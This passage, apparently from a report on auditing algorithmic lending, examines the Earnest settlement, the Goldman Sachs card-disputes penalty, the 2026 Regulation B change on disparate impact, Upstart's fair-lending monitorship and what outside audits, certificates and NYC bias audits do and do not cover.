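The rushed launch caused a more expensive problem outside the scope of the discrimination inquiry. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, penalised Goldman Sachs for mishandling customers' disputes about card payments. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024), the bank's board heard the results of an outside readiness assessment four days before the launch. The presentation listed "no significant impediments to launch" but described the disputes system as "not fully ready". Under the contract, Apple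 could seek $25 million for every 90 days of delay that Goldman Sachs caused.

The bank went ahead, and between August 2019 and at least December 2021 it sent late or never sent about 157,000 acknowledgements of disputes and about 145,000 letters explaining its decisions. It had to pay $19.8 million to customers and a $45 million penalty, according to the CFPB's case summary, *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

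The outside assessors had therefore found the weakness in time, but the board also received a reassuring overall conclusion. The board would have found it harder to disregard a conditional conclusion, such as one saying that the bank should not launch until the disputes system had passed a specified test.

### The allegations against Earnest

Earnest refinances student loans and makes new ones. It first applied fixed "knockout rules", which refused anyone who failed to meet certain conditions. Its models then scored the remaining applicants to recommend whether to approve them and at what interest rate.

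The Massachusetts Attorney General's investigation of Earnest ended in an assurance of discontinuance, a settlement that the state files in court instead of suing. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* covers allegations going back to 2014. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the cohort default rate, a federal figure for how often borrowers from a given college default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different scores because of how other people from their colleges had repaid. The Attorney General alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

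A regression that held the college's default rate constant could have missed this, as in the mortgage example. To find out whether a variable causes a disparity, an auditor has to score the same applicants with and without that variable and compare the approvals and the accuracy of the predictions.

The Attorney General also criticised decisions by Earnest's staff. Until 2018, loan officers could override the model's recommendations, although written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve exceptions. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no rule for weighing them and no practice for recording exceptions. An officer could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest allegedly then designed its model for new student loans partly to replicate earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the officers' preferences could also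 have influenced loans they did not review.

Until June 2023, Earnest used a knockout rule to reject applicants who did not have at least a green card, which gives permanent residence, before assessing whether they could repay. The Attorney General alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin and that Earnest failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest's policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met its fair lending rules, but the officer never received a written certification.

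### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to tell refused applicants why. A lender generally has 30 days to send a notice with specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them, according to *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* in the Federal Reserve's Consumer Compliance Outlook. The CFPB's official commentary requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons but does not specify how many.

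*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, by the trade association America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender can't just cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.

At Earnest, employees who refused an applicant chose the reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational factors that the models used, including the default rate of the applicant's college. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that when the true reason was missing, employees picked another one. An applicant whose college had counted against her might then be told that her income was too low, and waste time trying to raise it before reapplying.

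Earnest later used a model to generate reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without seeing how the lending model had reached its result. This is a good argument for recording the reasons when the decision is made. Goldman Sachs could also explain its decisions afterwards, but it had kept the factors behind them.

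### What Earnest agreed to do

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the cohort default rate and college rankings in its models, and drop the green card rule. It also has to set up controls similar to those in the evidence file for the invented card model.

Earnest must test its lending models for discrimination every year and define which events require an extra test. These may include a model update, a credible complaint from an employee or a change in regulatory guidance. At least once a year, it must list every lending model with its training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. It must also have a similar list of its knockout rules and their thresholds, which the federal model guidance of April 2026 does not cover.

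For each application, Earnest must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used the prediction, the decision and any price it offered. If the applicant took the loan, Earnest must also keep the repayment history, which lets a tester check whether the model's predictions were accurate for different groups. Earnest must keep its records of lending decisions for four years, which is longer than the federal 25 months but shorter than the five years that applicants generally have to sue. The settlement came almost eight years after Earnest stopped using the cohort default rate, so even a four-year rule would have let the firm delete most of the relevant records by then.

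Earnest must also use interpretable models, whose workings people can follow, and be able to check that each reason on every refusal notice is accurate. An internal oversight team is responsible for the tests and inventories, and any employee must be able to report concerns about bias to the team without repercussions.

The oversight team manages the work that an internal auditor would check, so it is not internal audit. The settlement does not require an internal audit function or an outside auditor. Earnest has 180 days to review its own compliance and may hire an independent firm to help. It then has 90 days to correct any problems and another 60 to report to the Attorney General, after which it must report annually for three years. The online lender Upstart, by contrast, accepted an outside monitor.

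The Attorney General can ask for raw data on Massachusetts customers, which makes it riskier for Earnest to submit a flattering report. The settlement is public, but the state must not disclose Earnest's confidential information, so applicants may never see the test results.

### Disparate impact after the 2026 federal rule

The federal government has since abandoned the legal theory behind much of the Earnest case. In April 2025, an executive order made it federal policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible. The order told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws that include it, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The CFPB then rewrote Regulation B, which implements ECOA. Since 21 July 2026, the regulation has stated that ECOA does not provide for an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The regulation now prohibits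 a neutral criterion only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group.

The CFPB bases its position in the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), mainly on the statute's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under employment and housing laws whose text refers to the effects of an action. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and the CFPB finds no similar language about effects in it. The agency also worries that fear of liability could lead lenders to consider race or sex when designing their policies.

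Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Opponents pointed out that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed an effects test, and that regulators had applied one for decades. Some argued that the growth of AI makes the test more important. That is a persuasive policy argument, because a model can learn to rely on a harmful variable without anyone intending it. But it does not show what Congress enacted, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

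Two lawsuits challenge the rule. In the first, filed in Washington in May, the plaintiffs argue that the rule is contrary to fifty years of authority from Congress, regulators and courts (National Fair Housing Alliance, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al*, 2026). They include two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders test for discrimination. Such firms could lose business under the rule, as American Banker's *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* points out. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The blog expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the Court may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second lawsuit in Massachusetts on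 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from a group whose lawyers represent them.

The rule did not change lenders' duty to give reasons for refusing credit. Disparate impact claims also remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, following a 2015 Supreme Court decision. State law also still applies. New York's regulator treated disparate impact as a violation of the fair lending laws it enforces, and the state's human rights law separately bans credit discrimination. In 2024, the Massachusetts Attorney General warned lenders that existing state consumer protection and anti-discrimination laws cover AI, according to the office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025).

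The Earnest settlement contains two claims about the cohort default rate. The first is that using it violated ECOA and therefore also state consumer protection law, a claim the new federal rule weakens. The second is that using it was an unfair practice under state law in its own right, which does not depend on how the CFPB reads ECOA. *Disparate Impact Lives*, by Gray, Hall and colleagues at the law firm Paul Hastings (2025), treats the settlement as a sign that disparate impact theory survives in the states. However, because Earnest settled, no court has ruled on the second claim.

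A lender with customers in these states therefore has good reason to keep testing for disparate impact. Its policy should cite state law as well as Regulation B, or managers may tell an auditor that the requirement no longer applies. The federal change also makes internal records more important, because investigators who have to prove intent will look for emails and minutes that show why staff chose a variable and what they knew about its effects.

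### What internal auditors could have found

New York's regulator ran its regression after the complaints, but the regression was credible because it used records that the bank had made when it decided the applications. A lender that has kept its data can run a missing test years later, so Earnest may still be able to test its old decisions for disparate impact. Lenders can't make up for a missing approval this way. Nobody can now create the certifications that Earnest's compliance officer should have received before the criteria came into use.

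If the allegations against Earnest are accurate, an internal auditor could have found several of the problems without any statistics:

| Alleged problem | Possible audit test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No certifications of new lending criteria | Ask the compliance officer for the certification of each criterion added that year | The auditor finds that there are none |
| Overrides without the required approval | Compare the model's recommendations with the final decisions, and look for an approval wherever they differ | The auditor finds the missing approvals, if Earnest kept the recommendations |
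| Wrong reasons for refusals | Compare the drop-down menu with the list of model inputs | The auditor finds the missing educational factors |
| No disparate impact testing | Ask for the latest test results | The auditor finds the gap, but not whether the models cause a disparity |
| Harm from the cohort default rate | Score past applicants with and without it, using estimates of their race | The auditor finds the harm only with specialist help |
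| Automatic refusals without a green card | Review every rule that can refuse an applicant, with a lawyer | The auditor finds the rule only if the audit covers more than the models |

The first test is the easiest and might have led to the others. If no one had certified any criterion, the auditor would have had an obvious reason to ask who had checked the cohort default rate.

At Goldman Sachs, an internal audit of fair lending might well have reached the same conclusion as the regulator and missed what angered customers. An auditor could have found that problem before the launch by giving service agents 20 test cases, including couples with very different credit limits, and asking them to explain each one. The disputes system needed a separate test, in which staff submitted sample disputes and checked whether the bank acknowledged and resolved them on time. The board already knew that this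 system was not fully ready, so the auditor would have helped most by repeating the test just before the launch and reporting any failure directly to the board.

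## Upstart: an outside monitor tests a lending model

Earnest's settlement left model testing to an internal team. The online lending company Upstart faced similar criticism over education data and in 2020 accepted outside testing under an agreement with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. The law firm Relman Colfax acted as monitor and published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024. It found lower approval rates for Black applicants and identified an alternative model that would have narrowed the gap. Upstart adopted most of the monitor's recommendations but rejected its recommendation on how much accuracy to give up for a fairer model.

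### Loan quotes for graduates of three universities

Upstart's model predicts whether a borrower will default or repay early, and partner banks use the results to approve and price loans. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center published quotes it had requested from Upstart's website for an imaginary 24-year-old New Yorker seeking to refinance $30,000 of student debt, changing only the college. A graduate of New York University would have paid $1,724 less over the life of the loan than a graduate of New Mexico State, which serves many Hispanic students, and $3,499 less than a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university.

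Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of the four reports, describes Upstart's reply. The Center had made 26 requests over two and a half months, all using the same real person's credit report. Upstart attributed about half of the price differences to changes in that report and in its own model during those months. The Center disputed this, and even by Upstart's account about half of the difference remained.

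Democratic senators then asked six companies, including Upstart and Earnest, how they used education data, according to a U.S. Senate review. Upstart disclosed that it sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight tiers, mainly by new students' average admission test scores. More than 95 per cent of historically Black colleges fell in the bottom half.

Before the monitor, Relman Colfax, began testing, Upstart stopped using test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belong to the same minority group. If graduates of such a college earn 10 per cent more than the average for these colleges, the model treats the college as 10 per cent above the average for all colleges. Relman Colfax did not measure the effect of these changes, so nobody outside Upstart can tell whether they helped Black applicants.

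### The terms of the monitorship

The three parties chose the monitor together, and Upstart paid the fee, capped at $1.75 million. Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) with Upstart and the Center, the fee could not depend on the monitor's conclusions, and Upstart could dismiss the monitor only for good cause. Relman Colfax brought in Sentrana, a machine learning company, and Bernard Siskin, a statistician at the consultancy BLDS.

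Upstart had to provide the data and documents the tests required, but it could withhold source code and details of its algorithms unless the monitor decided it reasonably needed them. In some early tests, the monitor saw generic labels instead of the variables' names.

The parties received confidential reports and had two weeks to comment on them. The monitor had the final say on the content, but the public versions could not include Upstart's specific test results or commercially sensitive information. The approval ratios for each racial group, which would show how large the problem was, therefore remain secret.

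Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time, but the parties agreed not to go to court to enforce the promise. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the two groups could end the agreement and regain the right to sue it for discrimination, which they had given up while the agreement was in force.

### Estimating race from name and address

Like the invented card bank, Upstart had to estimate applicants' race. It used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method the CFPB also uses, and the monitor relied on Upstart's estimates. BISG starts with census data on the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, then adjusts for where the applicant lives.

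Suppose that 40 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 per cent are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 10 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 2.5 of every 100,000 white Americans. For each group, BISG multiplies the two figures:

Black: 0.4 × 10 = 4

White: 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5

The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 4 / (4 + 1.5), or 73 per cent. The monitor counted such a person as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one (Relman Colfax, second report, 2021). Some testers instead assign people to a group only if the probability exceeds a cut-off such as 80 per cent, which would exclude this applicant and many others from mixed neighbourhoods.

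Weighting keeps everyone in the analysis but can hide a disparity. For example, two applicants with the same surname and neighbourhood might each have a 50 per cent estimated probability of being Black. If the lender refuses the one who is Black and approves the one who is white, the method counts each as half Black and half white and finds a 50 per cent approval rate for both groups. In other circumstances, weighting can exaggerate a disparity.

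The monitor did not test outcomes for Native American or multiracial applicants because BISG is too unreliable for these groups. The monitor estimated applicants' sex from their first names and took their age from their dates of birth.

### Gaps in approvals and prices

For approvals, the monitor used the adverse impact ratio. It looked for a fairer model whenever the gap in approval rates was statistically significant and the ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule's 0.80. The card bank in the earlier example, with a ratio of 0.81, would have had to look for a fairer model.

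To compare interest rates, the monitor used the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation of all applicants' rates. If Black applicants paid 22 per cent on average, white applicants paid 20 per cent and the standard deviation was 8 points, the result would be 0.25. The monitor's threshold was 0.30.

New York's regulator had compared Apple Card applicants who had equivalent credit characteristics, but Relman Colfax chose not to adjust for creditworthiness. A lender might be able to replace even a legitimate factor with one that predicts equally well and disadvantages fewer people.

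In the first quarter of 2021, Black applicants were approved less often than white applicants, and women less often than men, but only the approval ratio for Black applicants was below the 0.90 threshold. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced less favourable interest rates, though none of these differences exceeded 0.30. The approval ratio for Black applicants was again below 0.90 in the third quarter of 2021 and in Upstart's own data for early 2022.

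Upstart's internal analysis for the first quarter of 2021 also showed a racial gap in approvals by the monitor's measures, although the company had maintained that its tests had never identified unlawful discrimination. Both can be true because a gap alone is not a violation. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* quotes a statement in which Upstart called the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" and described its model as among the fairest on the market.

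The kind of gap a tester finds also depends on the bank's interest rate cap. A bank with a low cap refuses applicants whom the model rates as risky. A bank with a higher cap approves more of them but charges them higher rates, so the same disparity shows up in prices.

### Variables that stand in for race, sex or age

A lender may not use race in a credit model, or a variable that predicts repayment only or mainly because it is correlated with race. To look for such proxies, the monitor trained separate models to predict borrowers' race, sex and age from Upstart's variables. It compared their predictions with guesses based only on each group's share of borrowers. The F1 scores below, where 1 is perfect, combine the share of a group's members that a model identifies with how often it is right when it assigns someone to that group.

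| Characteristic | Guess from group shares | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The monitor concluded that the variables were weak predictors of race and sex. This was partly a judgement, because the monitor had not set a minimum for a meaningful improvement in the F1 score. However, no single variable passed a separate test of predictive strength.

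The variables did predict age well, unsurprisingly, since many credit factors measure length of time. The monitor therefore trained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without the suspect variables. Within a single age group, a variable that only stood in for age would contribute little. Removing the variables changed the model's performance, so they were probably not just proxies for age.

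Even so, Relman Colfax's third report (2022) recommended stricter limits on unconventional variables such as graduation year. For example, a lender can group together everyone who graduated more than a certain number of years ago.

These tests examined variables one at a time or as a set of inputs. A machine-learning model can also combine several harmless variables into a close proxy for race, and the monitor could not tell whether Upstart's model did this.

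### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

With older models, testers looked for alternatives by adding, dropping or swapping a few variables. Upstart's model had more than 1,500, so the monitor automated the search:

1. Choose a subset of the existing variables.
2. Adjust the settings that control how the model learns, and train it on that subset.
3. Measure its accuracy and the disparities it produces.
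4. Use optimisation software to choose further subsets, and repeat.
5. Run the most promising models through Upstart's pricing and approval software.

The monitor would reject an alternative that was meaningfully less accurate, failed ordinary validation or pushed another group below the thresholds. Under these thresholds, a trivial decline for one group doesn't block a large improvement for another. In the monitor's hypothetical example, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The monitor could accept this alternative, even though a rule against any deterioration would exclude it.

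The third report focuses on two alternatives, called Model 2 and Model 4. Accuracy here means Upstart's own measure of error, in which lower is better and which covers both default and early repayment:

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

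Both models improved approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 brought every group's ratio to 0.90 or above. Upstart would have earned more in fees from the additional loans, but its partners' expected profits would have fallen. The profit estimates assume the existing model's predictions are exactly right, although the monitor had found that the model overestimated defaults.

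Model 2 identified likely defaulters as well as the existing model did, which eased the concern that a fairer model would lead to loans for people who couldn't repay. Model 4 missed more defaulters but wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay. The monitor favoured Model 2 and considered Model 4 too inaccurate.

Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so Model 2 was out of date. The monitor therefore recommended that Upstart apply the monitor's method to future versions. This shifted the debate from whether to adopt one model to how much accuracy any fairer model could lose.

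### The dispute over accuracy

Upstart measured accuracy by cross-validation. It divided past loans into equal parts, called folds, then trained the model on all but one fold and measured its error on the one left out. It repeated this until each fold had been left out once. The error varied from fold to fold, and with five folds the monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points for the average. There was therefore about a 68 per cent chance that a similar test would give an average within 10 points of the original.

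The monitor proposed accepting a fairer model if its average error fell within that range. It argued that Upstart had already accepted any result in the range by deploying a model whose performance was uncertain by 10 points. For much the same reason, courts have allowed employers to treat job applicants with nearly equal test scores as tied.

Upstart instead compared the two models on the same folds and measured the difference directly. Invented errors, chosen to match the 10-point standard error and Model 2's 4.8-point gap, show how the two methods can disagree:

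| Fold | Existing model | Fairer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 475 | 5 |
| 2 | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| 3 | 500 | 504 | 4 |
| 4 | 510 | 515 | 5 |
| 5 | 530 | 535 | 5 |
| Average | 500 | 504.8 | 4.8 |

The fairer model is acceptable under the monitor's rule because 504.8 lies between 490 and 510. But it is clearly less accurate by Upstart's method, because it does worse on every fold and the standard error of the difference is only 0.2 points.

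Upstart argued that the monitor's approach was statistically unsound and would reduce its model's accuracy by an unacceptable amount. A bank might tolerate a small loss of accuracy, but Upstart's business depends on giving lenders and investors the most accurate predictions possible, because they can take their money elsewhere if loans underperform.

The monitor replied that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter in practice. It trained a pair of models on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher than the other model's. On loans from early 2019 it was only 0.4 points higher, and the fairer model did better on two of five groups of loans. The monitor treated this result with caution because it had used a simplified version of Upstart's model and had used later data to help choose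 the fairer model's variables.

It also argued that the existing model has been optimised for the chosen measure of accuracy, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse. Relman Colfax's final report (2024) warns that even an elaborate testing programme risks becoming "window-dressing" if the lender rejects every alternative that scores slightly worse.

Upstart has the better statistical argument about which model is more accurate, since comparing models on the same loans removes variation that affects both. Upstart also typically updates its model for a gain of as little as one point, which suggests that 4.8 points matter to it. The monitor's range depends on how the test is set up. With 15 folds, the range would shrink to about 5 points and Model 2 would still have qualified, but only narrowly, although nothing about the business would have changed.

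The monitor is right, however, that Upstart's test does not show how much a loss of accuracy matters. With enough data, the test could detect a difference too small for any investor to notice. Some lenders avoid the problem by setting a limit in advance, such as a 5 per cent fall in a standard measure of accuracy. The limit is often the same fall they accept before rebuilding a model. Agreeing on a limit before the search begins would also stop either side from choosing a rule to suit a particular model.

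The law did not set a limit either. Under the official commentary on Regulation B at the time, the test was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means, and the monitor acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

### Research since the monitorship

Later research has not settled the dispute. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) points out that courts and regulators have variously required an alternative to be "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or able to serve the same purpose. It describes a cost-benefit approach in which an alternative is preferable if it narrows disparities without an offsetting loss of accuracy, or if the gain in fairness outweighs the loss. Upstart and the monitor could both accept that principle and still disagree about Model 2, because the principle doesn't specify how many points of added error are acceptable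 in exchange for a fairer result.

Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US financial institutions test for discrimination. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending unit. These institutions usually do their most thorough testing on models that directly affect customers, and some of them sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. But they differ widely in how they test and search for alternatives, so neither Upstart nor the monitor could have pointed to one industry standard.

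Black and colleagues found that lenders did this work mainly because regulators examined them. The people who agreed to be interviewed may come from the more conscientious firms. The interviews also took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so lenders may now search less.

### What the monitor changed and what it could not compel

Upstart adopted the 0.90 threshold, the monitor's proxy tests and stricter limits on variables related to age. It also improved the disparity tests it runs before every model update. An internal team could have proposed these changes, but would have found it harder to insist on a threshold that created more work for the developers. The monitor published its methods in enough detail for others to use, and reports that some companies have drawn on them for their own testing.

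The safeguards for Upstart's confidential data made the monitor's tests much slower than similar work inside a company. The monitor had planned seven periodic reports by October 2023 but published three, the last in March 2024. It did not examine marketing or loan servicing, so its tests did not cover people who never saw an Upstart advertisement.

Before the monitorship ended, the monitor also couldn't confirm Upstart's claim that its replacement for the rejected recommendation can substantially reduce disparities. The replacement is a search method based on adversarial debiasing, an existing technique in which a second model detects disparities in the first and feeds back corrections. Citing operating costs, Upstart plans to use this method only when the approval ratio falls below 0.80 and to rely on a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90.

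Upstart also proposed a lending programme with lower rates for disadvantaged groups, which US law permits under certain conditions. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on it or endorse it.

After Upstart refused the accuracy rule, the groups' remedy under their agreement was to end it and regain the right to sue. Because of the 2026 change to Regulation B, a lender that refused a similar recommendation today would face less risk from such a lawsuit under federal law.

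## What outside auditors' opinions, certificates and published bias audits cover

Upstart's monitor tested one lending model in detail, under terms that two advocacy groups had negotiated. Most outside audits at financial firms are standard products with other purposes, and a bank may hold several of them although nobody outside has checked whether its credit model treats applicants fairly. Four are common:

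| Product | Who commissions it | What the auditor tests | What the public can read | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statement audit | The bank's audit committee | Whether the accounts contain material errors | The opinion, in the annual report | Harm to customers that hardly affects the accounts |
| SOC report on a supplier | The supplier | The supplier's controls | Usually nothing | Controls that the bank has to run itself |
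| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The firm or its supplier | The system for managing AI | The certificate and its scope | Whether a particular model is fair or accurate |
| New York City bias audit | The employer or its supplier | Results of hiring tools by sex and race | A summary of the results | Lending, and whether a gap is lawful |

### Financial statement audits

AI matters to a financial statement auditor when it helps produce a figure in the accounts. At a bank, the most important of these is usually the allowance for loan losses, the bank's estimate of how much its borrowers will fail to repay. US accounting rules require this estimate to cover the whole life of the loans, so it depends heavily on models.

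Suppose a bank has $10 billion of loans and its model predicts that it will lose 2 per cent of them, so it sets an allowance of $200 million. If the right figure is 2.5 per cent, the allowance is $50 million too low. Auditors often start by treating errors above 5 per cent of pre-tax profit as material, which is $20 million at a bank that earns $400 million before tax.

The auditor can test the bank's method, data and assumptions, make an independent estimate, or look at what happened after the year end. Machine learning makes testing the bank's method harder because the auditor may not be able to follow how the model produced its figure. Looking at later events helps only a little, because two months of defaults are weak evidence of losses on a five-year loan.

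Wrongly refused applicants hardly affect any of this because they are not in the loan book. The hypothetical $60 billion bank that misread incomes lost about $3 million a year in profit, which its auditor could reasonably ignore. Discrimination would matter to the auditor mainly if the bank faced a large fine or lawsuit.

The opinion in the annual report covers the accounts as a whole. For listed US companies, the auditor also describes the matters that required especially difficult judgement, which at banks often include the loan-loss allowance. The auditor outlines how it tested this estimate but doesn't publish the test results.

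The outside auditor may use internal audit's work after assessing whether the internal auditors are competent and objective and testing some of their work. How much the auditor can rely on that work depends on the risk. If internal audit has checked that staff reconcile loan balances every month, the auditor can do much less testing of that control. The loan-loss estimate involves so much judgement that the auditor also has to test it directly. In either case, the auditor alone is responsible for the opinion. US standards allow internal auditors to work under the outside auditor's supervision, while the UK regulator forbids this.

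Conflict-of-interest rules also restrict the other work that auditors may do for a client. The US Securities and Exchange Commission considers whether a service would make auditors check their own work, act as management, argue the client's case or share its interests. An accounting firm that built a client's loan-loss model would have to criticise its own product to report an error in it. Running the client's internal audit raises the same problem, because internal audit is part of the control system that the outside auditor assesses. An accounting firm therefore may not design an audit client's financial systems or run its internal audit of them, unless it is reasonable to conclude that the results will not be subject to the financial audit. Building a chatbot that gives branch opening hours might meet that condition, but the client's audit committee would still have to approve the work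 in advance.

### SOC reports on suppliers

A bank that buys a model often receives a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report on the supplier. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect clients' financial reporting. A SOC 2 report covers security and, if the supplier chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. For a type 2 report of either kind, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Clients normally receive these reports in confidence, though some suppliers publish a short version called SOC 3.

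Suppose the supplier of the invented card model sends the bank a SOC 2 report for January to June. The bank's problem began with version 4.2 on 14 August, after that period ended. Suppliers often issue a "bridge letter" for such gaps, stating that nothing important has changed, but the letter is the managers' own statement, which no auditor has tested.

The auditor lists exceptions (cases where a control failed) but can still give a clean opinion if the controls met their objectives overall. If the auditor sampled 25 software changes and found two without approval, the failure rate in the sample is 8 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 23 per cent because the sample is so small. A bank that reads only the opinion would not see either figure.

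The report also lists controls that the supplier expects its customers to operate. For example, the supplier may announce each new version and assume that the bank tests it before use, but the supplier's auditor doesn't check whether the bank does. In the case of the misread incomes, the data supplier had announced its change, so a clean report on the supplier would have been correct even though the bank refused the wrong people. The bank's internal auditors can use the list as a set of tests.

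Some suppliers also exclude the companies they depend on, such as a cloud host or the developer of a language model. The bank then needs separate evidence about those companies, and it may find that nobody has tested how the parts work together. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), Davis, Martin and Moon screened 4,259 documents for audits of how AI systems fit together and found 58. Nearly two-thirds of these proposed a method without applying an existing one, and only about 5 per cent concerned finance.

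Processing integrity, the part of SOC 2 that sounds closest to a test of the model, concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, measured against the system's specified purpose. A model that disadvantages Black applicants can still meet these criteria if it processes every application as its supplier specified.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and accounting firms' AI assurance

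ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out.

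A certifier first reviews the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the organisation does what it has written down. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year. Customers can see the certificate and its scope but usually not the certifier's report.

The standard sets no minimum accuracy for a model and no limit on disparities. Suppose the card bank has 40 AI systems and requires a fairness test for each one that affects customers. The certifier picks five systems at random and confirms that staff ran the required tests and that managers reviewed them. The card model has an 88 per cent chance of being left out. Even if it is picked, the certifier does not have to recalculate its adverse impact ratio of 0.81 or decide whether that ratio is acceptable.

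A certificate can also be narrow in scope. The AI developer Anthropic obtained one in January 2025, which gives a bank some evidence about how Anthropic manages its AI but none about how the bank uses Anthropic's models to answer borrowers.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit needs. It supplements a general standard for certifiers, which bars them from certifying a management system for two years after advising on it or carrying out its internal audits. National accreditation bodies check certifiers against these standards. A company can sell certificates without accreditation, so a bank needs to check who accredited the certifier as well as who signed the certificate.

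Accounting firms sell a more flexible form of assurance on AI. PwC launched Assurance for AI in 2025, and other large firms have announced similar services. The firms can issue opinions on AI under general standards for assurance on subjects other than accounts, such as the international standard ISAE 3000. These standards cover planning, evidence and reporting, and allow for reasonable or limited assurance. They don't define a fair or accurate model, so those criteria have to come from another source.

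The wording of the engagement therefore matters. If the card bank asks for an opinion on whether it followed its own fairness policy, the auditor can give a clean opinion even though the policy ignores statistical significance. If the bank asks whether the decision log has an entry for every application from July to September, the auditor has a clear criterion and should find the 60 missing entries. The auditor must be independent here too, so a firm that helped build the model could not give the opinion.

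### New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 has required published bias audits since July 2023. The law applies to banks only as employers and does not cover lending. It is still useful evidence for lenders because, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), New York was the first jurisdiction to require commercial users of algorithms to commission bias audits and publish the results.

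New York City's AI hiring law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must test the tool every year. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates the share selected in each group by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each group's share by that of the most-selected group to get an adverse impact ratio. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

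The rules set no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the result may lead to a discrimination claim under other laws. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules also let auditors decide how they access the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 bias audits they could find up to November 2024. Three-quarters of the reports used data on real candidates. Employers may pool these data with those of other firms that use the same tool, so a bank could in principle publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Another 16 per cent used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real data. In some of these reports, the auditor generated candidates' scores with a random number function.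 Random scores are the same on average for every group, so they provide no information about the tool.

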